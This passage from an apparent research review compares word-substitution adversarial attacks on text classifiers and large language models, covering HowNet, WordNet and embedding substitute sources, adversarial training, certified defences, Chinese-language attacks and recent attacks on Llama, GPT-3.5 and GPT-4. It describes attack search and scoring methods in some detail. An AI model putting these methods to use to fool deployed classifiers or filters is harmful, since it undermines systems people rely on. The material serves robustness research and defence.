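These percentages probably overstate how often a typical attack changes the label. If an alteration changes the correct answer, good models will tend to change their predictions, so including only texts that changed all three models' predictions favours such alterations. Inference is also harder for people. On unaltered examples, the workers' combined vote matched the official label 95% of the time on SST-2 but only 85% on MNLI, so some altered pairs would have failed without the alteration.

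AdvGLUE also leaves out SNLI, the inference dataset in the main HowNet experiments. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event, so substituting co-hyponyms could well change the correct label more often there than in the more varied texts of MNLI. Wang and colleagues did not test a WordNet attack separately, so the benchmark can't show whether HowNet's lead over WordNet on inference is real.

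### Odd wording can still expose an error

A defender of these attacks might reply that a good model should cope with strange wording. In an SST-2 example from Zang and colleagues, a reviewer says that some actors have so much charisma that "you'd be happy to listen to them reading the phone book". The HowNet attack changed "happy" to "jovial", and the model's answer became negative. The new wording is unnatural, but readers can still see that it is a compliment, so the model's answer is wrong.

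Naturalness matters only in some situations. Morris and colleagues mention people who share pirated documents. The readers know that someone has altered the file to get past a filter, and they don't care as long as they can understand it. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a phishing email in awkward English may get past a filter but fail to fool its human target. An attacker who needs to deceive both a model and a person therefore needs text that reads naturally, but a researcher looking for errors in a classifier does not.

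The reply works only for odd texts that keep their label. If the label has changed, the model's new answer may be correct. Other texts have no clear label, and counting a model as wrong on them assumes an answer that people could not agree on. Of the HowNet texts that reached AdvGLUE's workers, 40% on SST-2 and 54% on MNLI failed to get four matching votes out of five.

Even a genuine error may occur simply because the replacement word is rare. *BERT is Robust!* reports that, on Yelp, the median word PWWS replaced had occurred 5,715 times in the victim model's training data, and the median replacement 13 times. For TextFooler, the figures were 4,240 and 19. The gap was much smaller for BERT-Attack, at 4,521 and 3,398. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found that the HowNet attack also favours much rarer words, so some of its successes may show only that the model had seen too few examples of a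 word. That is a real weakness, but sememes aren't needed to find it. Researchers could test for it by replacing the same words with equally rare synonyms that people had already approved. If the model failed just as often, the rarity of HowNet's words would be enough to explain those errors.

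## Training and certified defences against different replacement sources

Developers can harden a model through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to its training data with their original labels. If the model learns to resist only the kind of replacement it has seen, an attacker can get round the defence by taking replacements from another source.

### Adversarial training with three sources

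Zang and colleagues tested this on SST-2. With each of their three complete attacks, they altered training sentences until they had 692 that fooled a BiLSTM, a tenth of the size of the training set. They added these to the training data, trained the BiLSTM again and ran all three attacks on it. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points:

| Attack | Success before | Embedding examples added | WordNet examples added | HowNet examples added | HowNet examples with the right label added |
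|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic search | 67.7% | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| WordNet, greedy search | 73.3% | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| HowNet, particle swarm | 93.8% | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

Training on HowNet examples gave some protection against all three attacks, while training on WordNet examples helped almost only against the WordNet attack. Zang and colleagues say that HowNet examples protect a model better than an attack's own examples do. That is true for the embedding attack, but WordNet examples did slightly better against the WordNet attack.

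All of these effects are small. Even in the best case, the HowNet attack succeeded 89.5% of the time. If each test used 1,000 sentences, as the main experiments did, chance could produce a difference of about four points for the embedding and WordNet attacks and a little over two for the HowNet attack. The decimals suggest the figures are averages of three runs, which would narrow these margins, but most of the gaps between columns are still too small to rank the sources.

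The search method may also explain part of HowNet's advantage. An attack that breaks 94% of sentences can supply training examples of almost every kind, while the other two supply examples only from the sentences they break.

For the last column, Zang and colleagues picked 692 HowNet examples by hand that had kept their correct label. Human raters had confirmed the label of only about 70% of the HowNet texts that fooled the BiLSTM, so roughly 200 of the ordinary 692 may have had the wrong label and taught the model a wrong answer. Using the hand-picked set instead improved protection against every attack by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The other two sources had no hand-picked version, so this column can't be compared fairly with theirs.

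### Examples that fool a second model

When BERT and the BiLSTM each classified the texts that Zang and colleagues had made to fool the other model, their accuracy was:

| Attack | BERT: IMDB | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: SNLI | BiLSTM: IMDB | BiLSTM: SST-2 | BiLSTM: SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 81.9% | 70.6% | 61.3% | 86.6% | 65.7% | 49.7% |
| WordNet | 77.3% | 64.9% | 65.3% | 81.6% | 58.7% | 45.2% |
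| HowNet | 75.8% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 46.9% |

The dataset mattered much more than the source. On texts made to fool BERT, the BiLSTM was about 80% accurate for IMDB but less than 50% accurate for SNLI. It would have made some of the SNLI errors anyway, since it gets about 16% of unaltered pairs wrong. Others may come from replacements that changed the correct answer.

### Training on one source and attacking with another

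*SemRoDe* reports a larger test of the same question with four sources, though without HowNet. It starts from the observation that BERT's internal vectors for altered texts form clusters apart from those for the originals. Its training method adds a penalty for this separation:

loss = classification loss + λ × distance(originals, altered texts)

The distance compares the two groups as a whole, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The altered texts came from a tenth of the training data. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack on the film-review sentences of MR, meaning the share of all test texts that it still classified correctly:

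| Training | WordNet attack (PWWS) | Masked-model attack (BERT-Attack) | Counter-fitted attack (TextFooler) | GloVe attack (TextBugger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler examples added | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| Penalty, WordNet examples | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Penalty, BERT-Attack examples | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| Penalty, TextFooler examples | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
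| Penalty, TextBugger examples | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

Adding adversarial examples to the training data without the penalty did not help, even against the attack that produced them. With the penalty, protection transferred almost completely to attacks that used other replacement sources. Within each column, the four training sources differ by at most three points.

The model probably achieved this by learning to depend less on any single word. It can't have done so by memorising replacements, because the WordNet and counter-fitted lists for a word have an average Jaccard overlap of only 1.6%. Depending less on single words would also help against HowNet, but all four attacks used the same greedy search, and the protection weakened considerably when the attacker switched to other search methods, including the particle swarm that the HowNet attack uses.

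The same paper contains a direct test of how much the length of the candidate lists matters. It kept TextFooler's source and search fixed and changed only the number of candidates per word, before filtering:

| Candidates per word | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% |

Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell by almost 11 points when the number of candidates rose from five to ten. This supports the view that HowNet's longer lists explain much of its success. However, longer embedding lists also contain more distant words, so the test does not fully separate quantity from quality.

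### What a certificate proves

A model that survives an attack may still fail against a better search. Certified robustness is stronger, because it is a proof that no combination of allowed replacements changes the answer. For a text x with words w₁ to w_N and correct label y, the model f must satisfy

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), where S(x) = {w₁′ … w_N′ : each wᵢ′ is wᵢ or belongs to C(wᵢ)}

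C(w) is the candidate set the defender chose for the word w. The proof covers every text in S(x). If an attacker replaces even one word w with a word outside C(w), the new text is not in S(x) and the certificate does not apply to it.

C(w) usually contains up to eight neighbours of w within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors. An eight-word sentence can then have up to 9^8 = 43,046,721 versions, too many to test for every sentence. Interval bound propagation instead draws a box around the vectors of each word and its candidates, then calculates how far the model's output can move while the inputs stay inside their boxes. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the model classifies every version correctly.

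The boxes also contain many points that aren't words, so the calculation is conservative, and training a model to pass it reduces ordinary accuracy. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) reports that this training lowered an LSTM's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89.1% to 77.6%. The paper's own method moves each word's vector towards those of its neighbours and away from those of randomly chosen words, but it doesn't provide a proof of robustness. With this method, BERT kept 81.2% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS and 80.0% under the particle swarm attack, compared with 16.6% and 1.9% after ordinary training.

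PWWS normally uses WordNet, and the particle swarm attack normally uses HowNet. In this paper, however, all four attacks apparently took their substitutes from the defence's neighbour lists and differed only in how they searched. On Yahoo! Answers, a topic-classification dataset, each attack left the defended BERT with 70.0% accuracy. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the defence would work against substitutes from WordNet or HowNet.

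### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how strongly a model can react to any change in its input vectors. Their growth bound matrix, M, has one entry for each pair of an output i and an input coordinate j. The entry is at least as large as the steepest slope of that output with respect to that input. If a replacement moves coordinate j by δⱼ, the output Fᵢ can change by no more than

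|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|

Training penalises large entries in M. If the remaining bound is too small to overturn the correct label's lead, the answer is certified. The penalty does not use a synonym list, so it does not favour any source of replacements. The neighbour sets, again up to eight words within a distance of 0.5, define the texts the certificate is meant to cover.

The successor method, S-GBT, also penalises curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. Bouri and colleagues add a second term to the bound:

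½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where T limits the second derivatives. They describe the result as a tighter guarantee, but the first term is already a valid limit by itself, and adding a positive number to it can only loosen it. Any benefit must therefore come from the effect of the penalty on training.

Both papers also use "certified robust accuracy" for something weaker than a proof. Their figures give accuracy under particular attacks, not the share of texts with a certificate. The formulas apply to one part of the network, such as a single LSTM cell, so a proof about the final label would have to extend the bound through the rest. The main results include:

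| Dataset and model | Training | Unaltered texts | PWWS | Genetic attack | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM | Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| | Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| | S-GBT | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | Ordinary | 72.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| | Growth bound matrix | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| | S-GBT | 63.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

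Bouri and colleagues tested S-GBT by attacking only texts that the model had already classified correctly. On Yahoo! Answers, it kept 90.7% accuracy on those texts against the particle swarm attack. Since the model classifies 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, its accuracy under attack across all texts is 57.4%. The reported 90.7% is 23 points above the older method's figure, but the 2025 paper does not mention restricting the attack to correctly classified texts. If its figures cover all texts, S-GBT is about ten points worse, and the same conversion puts it behind the older method in all twelve combinations of dataset, model and attack.

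According to both papers, PWWS used WordNet, the genetic attack used counter-fitted embeddings and the particle swarm used HowNet. If so, the growth bound matrix protected these two models best against the particle swarm, which is surprising because that is usually the strongest of the three attacks. However, it is unclear whether the neighbour sets also restricted the attacks. The figures for ordinary training and the older defences match those in the 2022 paper, where the particle swarm apparently used embedding neighbours. The new method and the older ones may therefore have been tested against different replacement words, although their results appear in the same column.

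By contrast, when Bouri and Saoud tested their defence on S4, a newer type of sequence model, the model's accuracy on IMDB was lower under the HowNet attack (42.6%) than under PWWS (49.4%) or TextFooler (52.6%).

### HowNet words outside the certified set

Bouri and Saoud say it is unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the attacker's synonym set. For example, HowNet offers 63 replacements for "pie", but a certificate over eight neighbours can cover at most eight of them. The other 55 or more might be harmless, but the certificate gives no assurance about them.

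A growth bound could cover some of these words, because it depends on how far the vector moves and not on where the word came from, but many HowNet words are probably too far away. In counter-fitted vectors, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found an average cosine distance of 0.66 between the HowNet attack's replacements and the original words. For vectors of length 1, that is a Euclidean distance of about 1.15, more than twice the limit of 0.5. As a rough guide, the first term of the bound would be 2.3 times as large as for a neighbour at the limit, and the curvature term about five times. The model's answer might still be correct, but proving that it is would be much harder.

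A defender could add HowNet's candidates to the certified sets, but this would enlarge the boxes or distances and make proofs harder to obtain. Words with several senses would also draw unrelated words together. Yang, Wang and He give this as the reason that accuracy on unaltered texts fell to its lowest level when they pulled neighbours together without pushing other words away. HowNet's lists could similarly draw "pear" and "IBM" together, since both can replace "apple".

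In inference tasks, such a certificate could guarantee a mistake. If replacing "pie" with "cheese" turns an entailment into a contradiction, a model certified to give the same answer to both versions must get one of them wrong. The same guarantee would be useful for a sentiment classifier, because the swap leaves the sentiment unchanged.

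## Chinese text and large language models

Most of the evidence on sources of replacement words comes from English text and older classifiers. An attack on a Chinese model can use HowNet where an English attack would use WordNet. There is less evidence for large language models. A 2023 benchmark includes the HowNet attack, but later attacks mostly use other sources.

### Attacks on Chinese classifiers

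Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, adapted English attacks to Chinese and ran them on two models, with 500 texts for each attack. The first was a BERT model that classifies online shopping reviews as positive or negative, and the second was a RoBERTa model trained on news. The second model's labels are topics such as sport, culture and financial news, so the study doesn't test inference, although the paper calls this task entailment. Both models classified about 90% of unaltered texts correctly.

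Chinese writing has no spaces between words, and a word can have one character or several, so an attack has to divide the text into words before it can look any of them up. Liu and colleagues used a program called Jieba to do this. Some text can be divided in more than one way. The characters 研究生命, for example, can form "research" and "life" (研究 / 生命) or "graduate student" and "fate" (研究生 / 命). If the division is wrong, the attack replaces a word that the sentence doesn't contain. If the program returns a compound that HowNet's editors never annotated, the attack has no candidates for it. The division also determines how many words a text has, which affects its modification rate.

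Dividing the text into words first keeps a synonym attack from replacing only part of a word. It also limits the choice of masked language model, because many Chinese models predict single characters. Liu and colleagues therefore used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that can predict Chinese words of several characters.

Their HowNet rule takes the five words whose sememes are most similar to the original's, whereas Zang and colleagues, working in English, accepted every word with identical sememes. The limit keeps the lists short but doesn't make them precise. If more than five words have the same sememes as the original, they should all tie for first place, and which five are kept is arbitrary.

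Liu and colleagues compared HowNet with the masked language model and two sources suited to Chinese writing, sound-alike and look-alike replacements. Sound-alike replacements have the same pronunciation as the original character, and look-alike replacements share part of its written form. Four attacks used one source each, and a fifth tried all four on each word. Every attack replaced words in order of importance and rejected texts whose sentence similarity to the original fell below 0.9. Four volunteers then rated 30 altered texts from each attack on a scale of 1 to 5 for fluency and for whether the original label still fitted.

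| Source | Success: reviews | Success: news | Label: reviews | Label: news | Fluency: reviews | Fluency: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 56.5% | 75.0% | 2.94 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 3.07 |
| Masked language model | 48.0% | 75.8% | 3.41 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 3.90 |
| Sound-alikes | 49.6% | 86.2% | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Look-alikes | 31.0% | 59.8% | 3.75 | 3.90 | 3.31 | 3.73 |
| All four | 87.5% | 98.0% | 3.13 | 2.97 | 2.94 | 3.43 |

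HowNet was the most successful single source on reviews, but on news it only matched the masked language model and did much worse than the sound-alikes. Volunteers rated its texts the least fluent on both datasets. They also gave it the lowest label ratings of the four single sources, though with 30 texts per attack, the 0.1 gap between HowNet and the masked language model on news is weak evidence of a difference.

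The similarity check lowered HowNet's success rate on reviews by almost 25 percentage points, from 81.2%, and the masked model's by fewer than six, from 53.7%. This fits the English results, in which each HowNet replacement appeared to reduce similarity more than a replacement from another source did. On news, the check made almost no difference to any attack, which is odd because the HowNet attack changed more than a third of the words.

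Liu and colleagues blame HowNet's low ratings on words that don't fit the context. They argue that most models can handle common synonyms, so successful attacks tend to rely on distant and unusual ones. In a news item about the death of an anime director, the HowNet attack replaced "director" with a word for the lead player in an orchestra. The model's label changed from entertainment to culture, which is arguably reasonable for the new text. A better example is a review that called a screen's colours "terrible". The attack changed this to a word meaning "low-grade", and the model rated the review as positive even though the reviewer still told people not to buy the product.

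The masked model made the same kind of error it makes in English. In a hotel review, it changed "there is no Wi-Fi" to "use Wi-Fi", which removes one of the complaints.

Sound-alikes instead scored well because Chinese readers often see such mistakes in typed text and can recover the intended word. In one review that begins 不好 ("not good"), the attack replaced the first character with 部 ("department"), which has the same pronunciation. This removed "not" from the model's input but left "good". The attack tests tolerance of misspelling, so its high ratings don't show that it finds better synonyms than HowNet.

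Adversarial training helped against all the attacks. After Liu and colleagues trained the review model on altered texts, HowNet's success rate with the similarity check fell from 56.5% to 43.3%, still the highest of the single sources. They did not test Chinese embeddings or a Chinese WordNet, so the only Chinese evidence on those two sources concerns the quality of the lists, not attacks.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

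*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's models, contains the main test of HowNet substitution on large language models. It first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, a set of texts made to fool BERT-type models and then filtered by human workers. It also introduced AdvGLUE++, which contains new texts made to fool three open models descended from Meta's LLaMA (Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 13B and StableVicuna 13B).

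AdvGLUE++ uses five word-level attacks. They include SememePSO, which is the HowNet attack by Zang and colleagues, as well as TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The attacks needed one change to work on models that generate text. Instead of reading a classifier's output, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer after the prompt. The researchers then tested whether the resulting texts also fooled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they never attacked directly. The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks:

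| Texts made to fool | Tested on | TextFooler (embeddings) | BERT-Attack (masked model) | SememePSO (HowNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type models (AdvGLUE) | GPT-4 | 24.9% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 30.3% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| Alpaca | GPT-4 | 40.9% | 52.3% | 42.6% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Vicuna | GPT-4 | 57.2% | 50.8% | 56.7% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 62.7% | 58.6% |
| StableVicuna | GPT-4 | 28.9% | 38.8% | 31.2% |
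| | GPT-3.5 | 37.1% | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The HowNet attack ranks first in only one of the eight rows, and by less than a point. HowNet's large lead over embeddings in some of the BERT experiments doesn't reappear here. However, the five attacks also differ in their search methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of the substitution source. The attacks also don't include PWWS, the usual WordNet attack.

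*SemAttack* (2022), an attack that works in several languages, was more successful on average than all three on texts from Alpaca or StableVicuna, but much less successful than they were on texts from Vicuna.

The averages are also less reliable than they look, because they give each task equal weight and some tasks seem to have contributed very few texts. On one version of MNLI, for example, the HowNet texts made to fool Vicuna had a success rate of 81.82% against both GPT models, which is the rate that 9 out of 11 would give. The success rates for AdvGLUE++ also count every wrong answer, including those the models would have given without the word changes. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4 was wrong on about 12% of the unaltered texts used to make AdvGLUE, and GPT-3.5 on about 21%.

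The results for QQP, the question-matching task, suggest a more serious problem: many of the AdvGLUE++ labels are wrong. GPT-4 was right on 92.2% of the AdvGLUE texts for this task but on only 23.1% of the AdvGLUE++ texts made to fool Alpaca, while guessing would be right about half the time. Wrong labels are the most likely explanation for a capable model doing this much worse than guessing. Replacing a word in one question can easily turn it into a different question, so that the two no longer match and the correct answer becomes "no". HowNet and TextFooler had almost the same success rate on these texts, 75.5% and 76.9%. *DecodingTrust* describes human validation for AdvGLUE but mentions none in its account of how the researchers made AdvGLUE++.

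The researchers also tried warning the models that someone might have added typos or replaced words with synonyms. The warning raised GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE only from 78.2% to 78.4%, and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's.

### Three recent attacks

Newer attacks are designed for an attacker who sees only the model's answer or cannot query the model freely. CEAttack, SEP-Attack and LBA are three examples, and none uses sememes.

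Formento and colleagues take CEAttack's candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. The attack selects up to five words at random, tries the candidates for each, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the confidence that the model states. To turn words into numbers, it asks the model for several guesses and then for a confidence level for each guess, from "lowest" to "highest". A guess adds one point to its class, plus one to five points for its level. If α_c is the total for class c, the estimated probability is

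μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ

Suppose a model makes 15 positive guesses with "high" confidence, worth five points each, and five negative ones with "low" confidence, worth three each. The totals are 75 and 15, and the estimate for "positive" is about 0.83.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, avoid searching on the victim altogether. Their attack makes its texts with a group of older models and then sends the ten most promising to the victim. It scores a text X with correct label y by

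δ = Σₙ wₙ [Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, y′)]

where Mₙ is the confidence of model n, y′ is any wrong label and wₙ is the weight of that model. A low score means that the group is close to a wrong answer. The attack deliberately replaces too many words, then restores the originals that matter least. It repeats this with several sets of weights, because nobody knows in advance which of the older models most resembles the victim. The paper says only that replacements come from a "synonym set", without naming the source.

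*LBA* doesn't name its source of synonyms either. The attack replaces random words until the victim model's answer changes, then samples further replacements to bring the text closer to the original. It favours positions where changes have often altered the answer, and it favours fluent texts with few changes and high similarity to the original.

| Attack | Victim model | Dataset | Success | Similarity |
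|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAttack | Llama 3 8B | SST-2 | 19.7% | 0.88 |
| | | AG News | 30.7% | 0.93 |
| | | StrategyQA | 45.7% | 0.89 |
| | Mistral 7B | SST-2 | 17.9% | 0.88 |
| | | AG News | 38.3% | 0.93 |
| | | StrategyQA | 39.3% | 0.90 |
| SEP-Attack | Llama 3 8B | AG News | 38.7% | Not reported |
| | | Yelp | 65.0% | Not reported |
| | Mistral 7B | AG News | 41.6% | Not reported |
| | | Yelp | 72.9% | Not reported |
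| | GPT-3.5 | AG News | 32.3% | Not reported |
| | | Yelp | 64.4% | Not reported |
| LBA | Llama 2 7B | MR | 89.6% | 0.83 |
| | | Yelp | 63.1% | 0.88 |
| | Vicuna 7B | MR | 96.6% | 0.87 |
| | | Yelp | 74.7% | 0.91 |
| | GPT-4o (a small version) | MR | 71.7% | 0.79 |
| | | Yelp | 50.7% | 0.77 |

The success rates of CEAttack and LBA measure different things. CEAttack rejects any text with an angular similarity below 0.84 (a cosine of about 0.88). In four of LBA's six rows, the average cosine is too low to pass this check. In Chiang and Lee's test, replacing words with random ones usually left a cosine of about 0.80 or more, so LBA's scores of 0.77 and 0.79 on GPT-4o are poor evidence that the attack preserved the meaning.

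LBA's success rates also reflect the random replacements that every attack in that comparison starts from, rather than LBA's search. The attacks all have the same rate and differ only in how well they repair the text afterwards. The rates show that replacing enough random words with supposed synonyms changes a model's answer. In one of the paper's examples, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks" in a restaurant review and fooled a Llama model. Readers would still recognise the review as praise, but they would notice the change.

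Ten volunteers labelled texts that LBA had altered to attack BERT, 50 from each of two datasets. They gave the correct label 90.6% of the time for long IMDB reviews and 70.4% of the time for single MR sentences. On MR, LBA had to change 19.8% of words to fool GPT-4o, compared with 12.4% for BERT under the query limit used in the human check. The texts that fooled GPT-4o therefore probably kept their labels less often.

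SEP-Attack succeeds against Llama 3 on Yelp 65% of the time, counting a success if any of its ten texts fools the victim model. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would reach the same rate, though attempts on one review aren't independent. Two earlier transfer attacks succeeded only 9% to 22% of the time under similar conditions, so SEP-Attack clearly improves on them. But *SEP-Attack* reports no similarity scores or human ratings, and in its examples "good performances" becomes "adequate performances" and "organisation" becomes "organisms".

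The wording of the prompt can affect accuracy as much as the attack does. Llama 3 8B classified 61.6% of unaltered AG News texts correctly with CEAttack's prompts and 81.6% in the SEP-Attack experiments. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, it answered only 60.2% correctly before CEAttack altered the text. Many of those correct answers may have been close to guesses, which would make them easy to overturn.

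CEAttack gives some evidence that the number of candidates still matters for large language models. Its success rate rose when Formento and colleagues allowed more candidates per word or more changed words. Its errors resemble those of older embedding attacks. It changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama 3's classification switched from positive to negative. "Heed" is ungrammatical there, and "blithely" suggests carelessness, so there was some reason to doubt the positive label.

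### Why recent attacks use other sources

Counter-fitted embeddings are the most common choice among the few recent attacks with a stated source of substitute words. CEAttack uses them, and Liu and colleagues use them in HQA-VLAttack to avoid the antonyms that a masked language model can produce.

Other researchers accept that risk and add a filter. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack on large language models that masks verbs and plural nouns, uses BERT to fill the gaps, and selects from the predictions by the cosine similarity of BERT's word vectors. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) still takes synonyms from WordNet and ranks them by distance in GloVe vectors. Its attacks aim to lower the confidence that a model states, and the main targets are Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Other attacks in the paper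 use typos and added trigger words. The most effective attack reduced average confidence by up to 30%.

None of this is evidence against HowNet. Formento and colleagues and *LBA* mention the attack by Zang and colleagues only for its search method and don't compare its candidates with their own. Habit may explain much of the preference. TextFooler is a standard baseline, and attacks that use the same kind of candidates are easier to compare with it.

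Robustness research in 2026 has also moved towards simpler changes, made without searching for the most damaging word. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) replaces words with WordNet synonyms, but its victim models are GPT-2, from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models, from 2024. *Brittlebench* (2026) requires a changed question to keep its correct answer. The word-level changes rated riskiest in the paper are typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words, none of which needs a source of synonyms.

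In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), replacing words with synonyms reduced a language model's reliability in marking students' answers more than typos or scanning errors did. The model may have been right to reject some of the altered answers, because the new word had changed their meaning or broken their grammar. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) separates concept replacement from synonym replacement, which attacks often mix. Concept replacement reduced the accuracy of medical paper classifiers more than synonym replacement did.

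Some tests of code generation change a task's meaning on purpose. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) describes earlier work that changed "ascending order" to "descending order" in a programming task, which left the task valid but required a different program. The paper also notes that many researchers alter such tasks with synonyms, which they choose in slightly different ways.

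There is no known test of sememe-based substitution on a model released in 2026, though one may exist. The BERT results can't substitute for such a test, because many of the HowNet attack's replacement words were rare in the victim models' training data, and a model trained on far more text may handle those words well. A newer model may also have weaknesses that BERT did not have.
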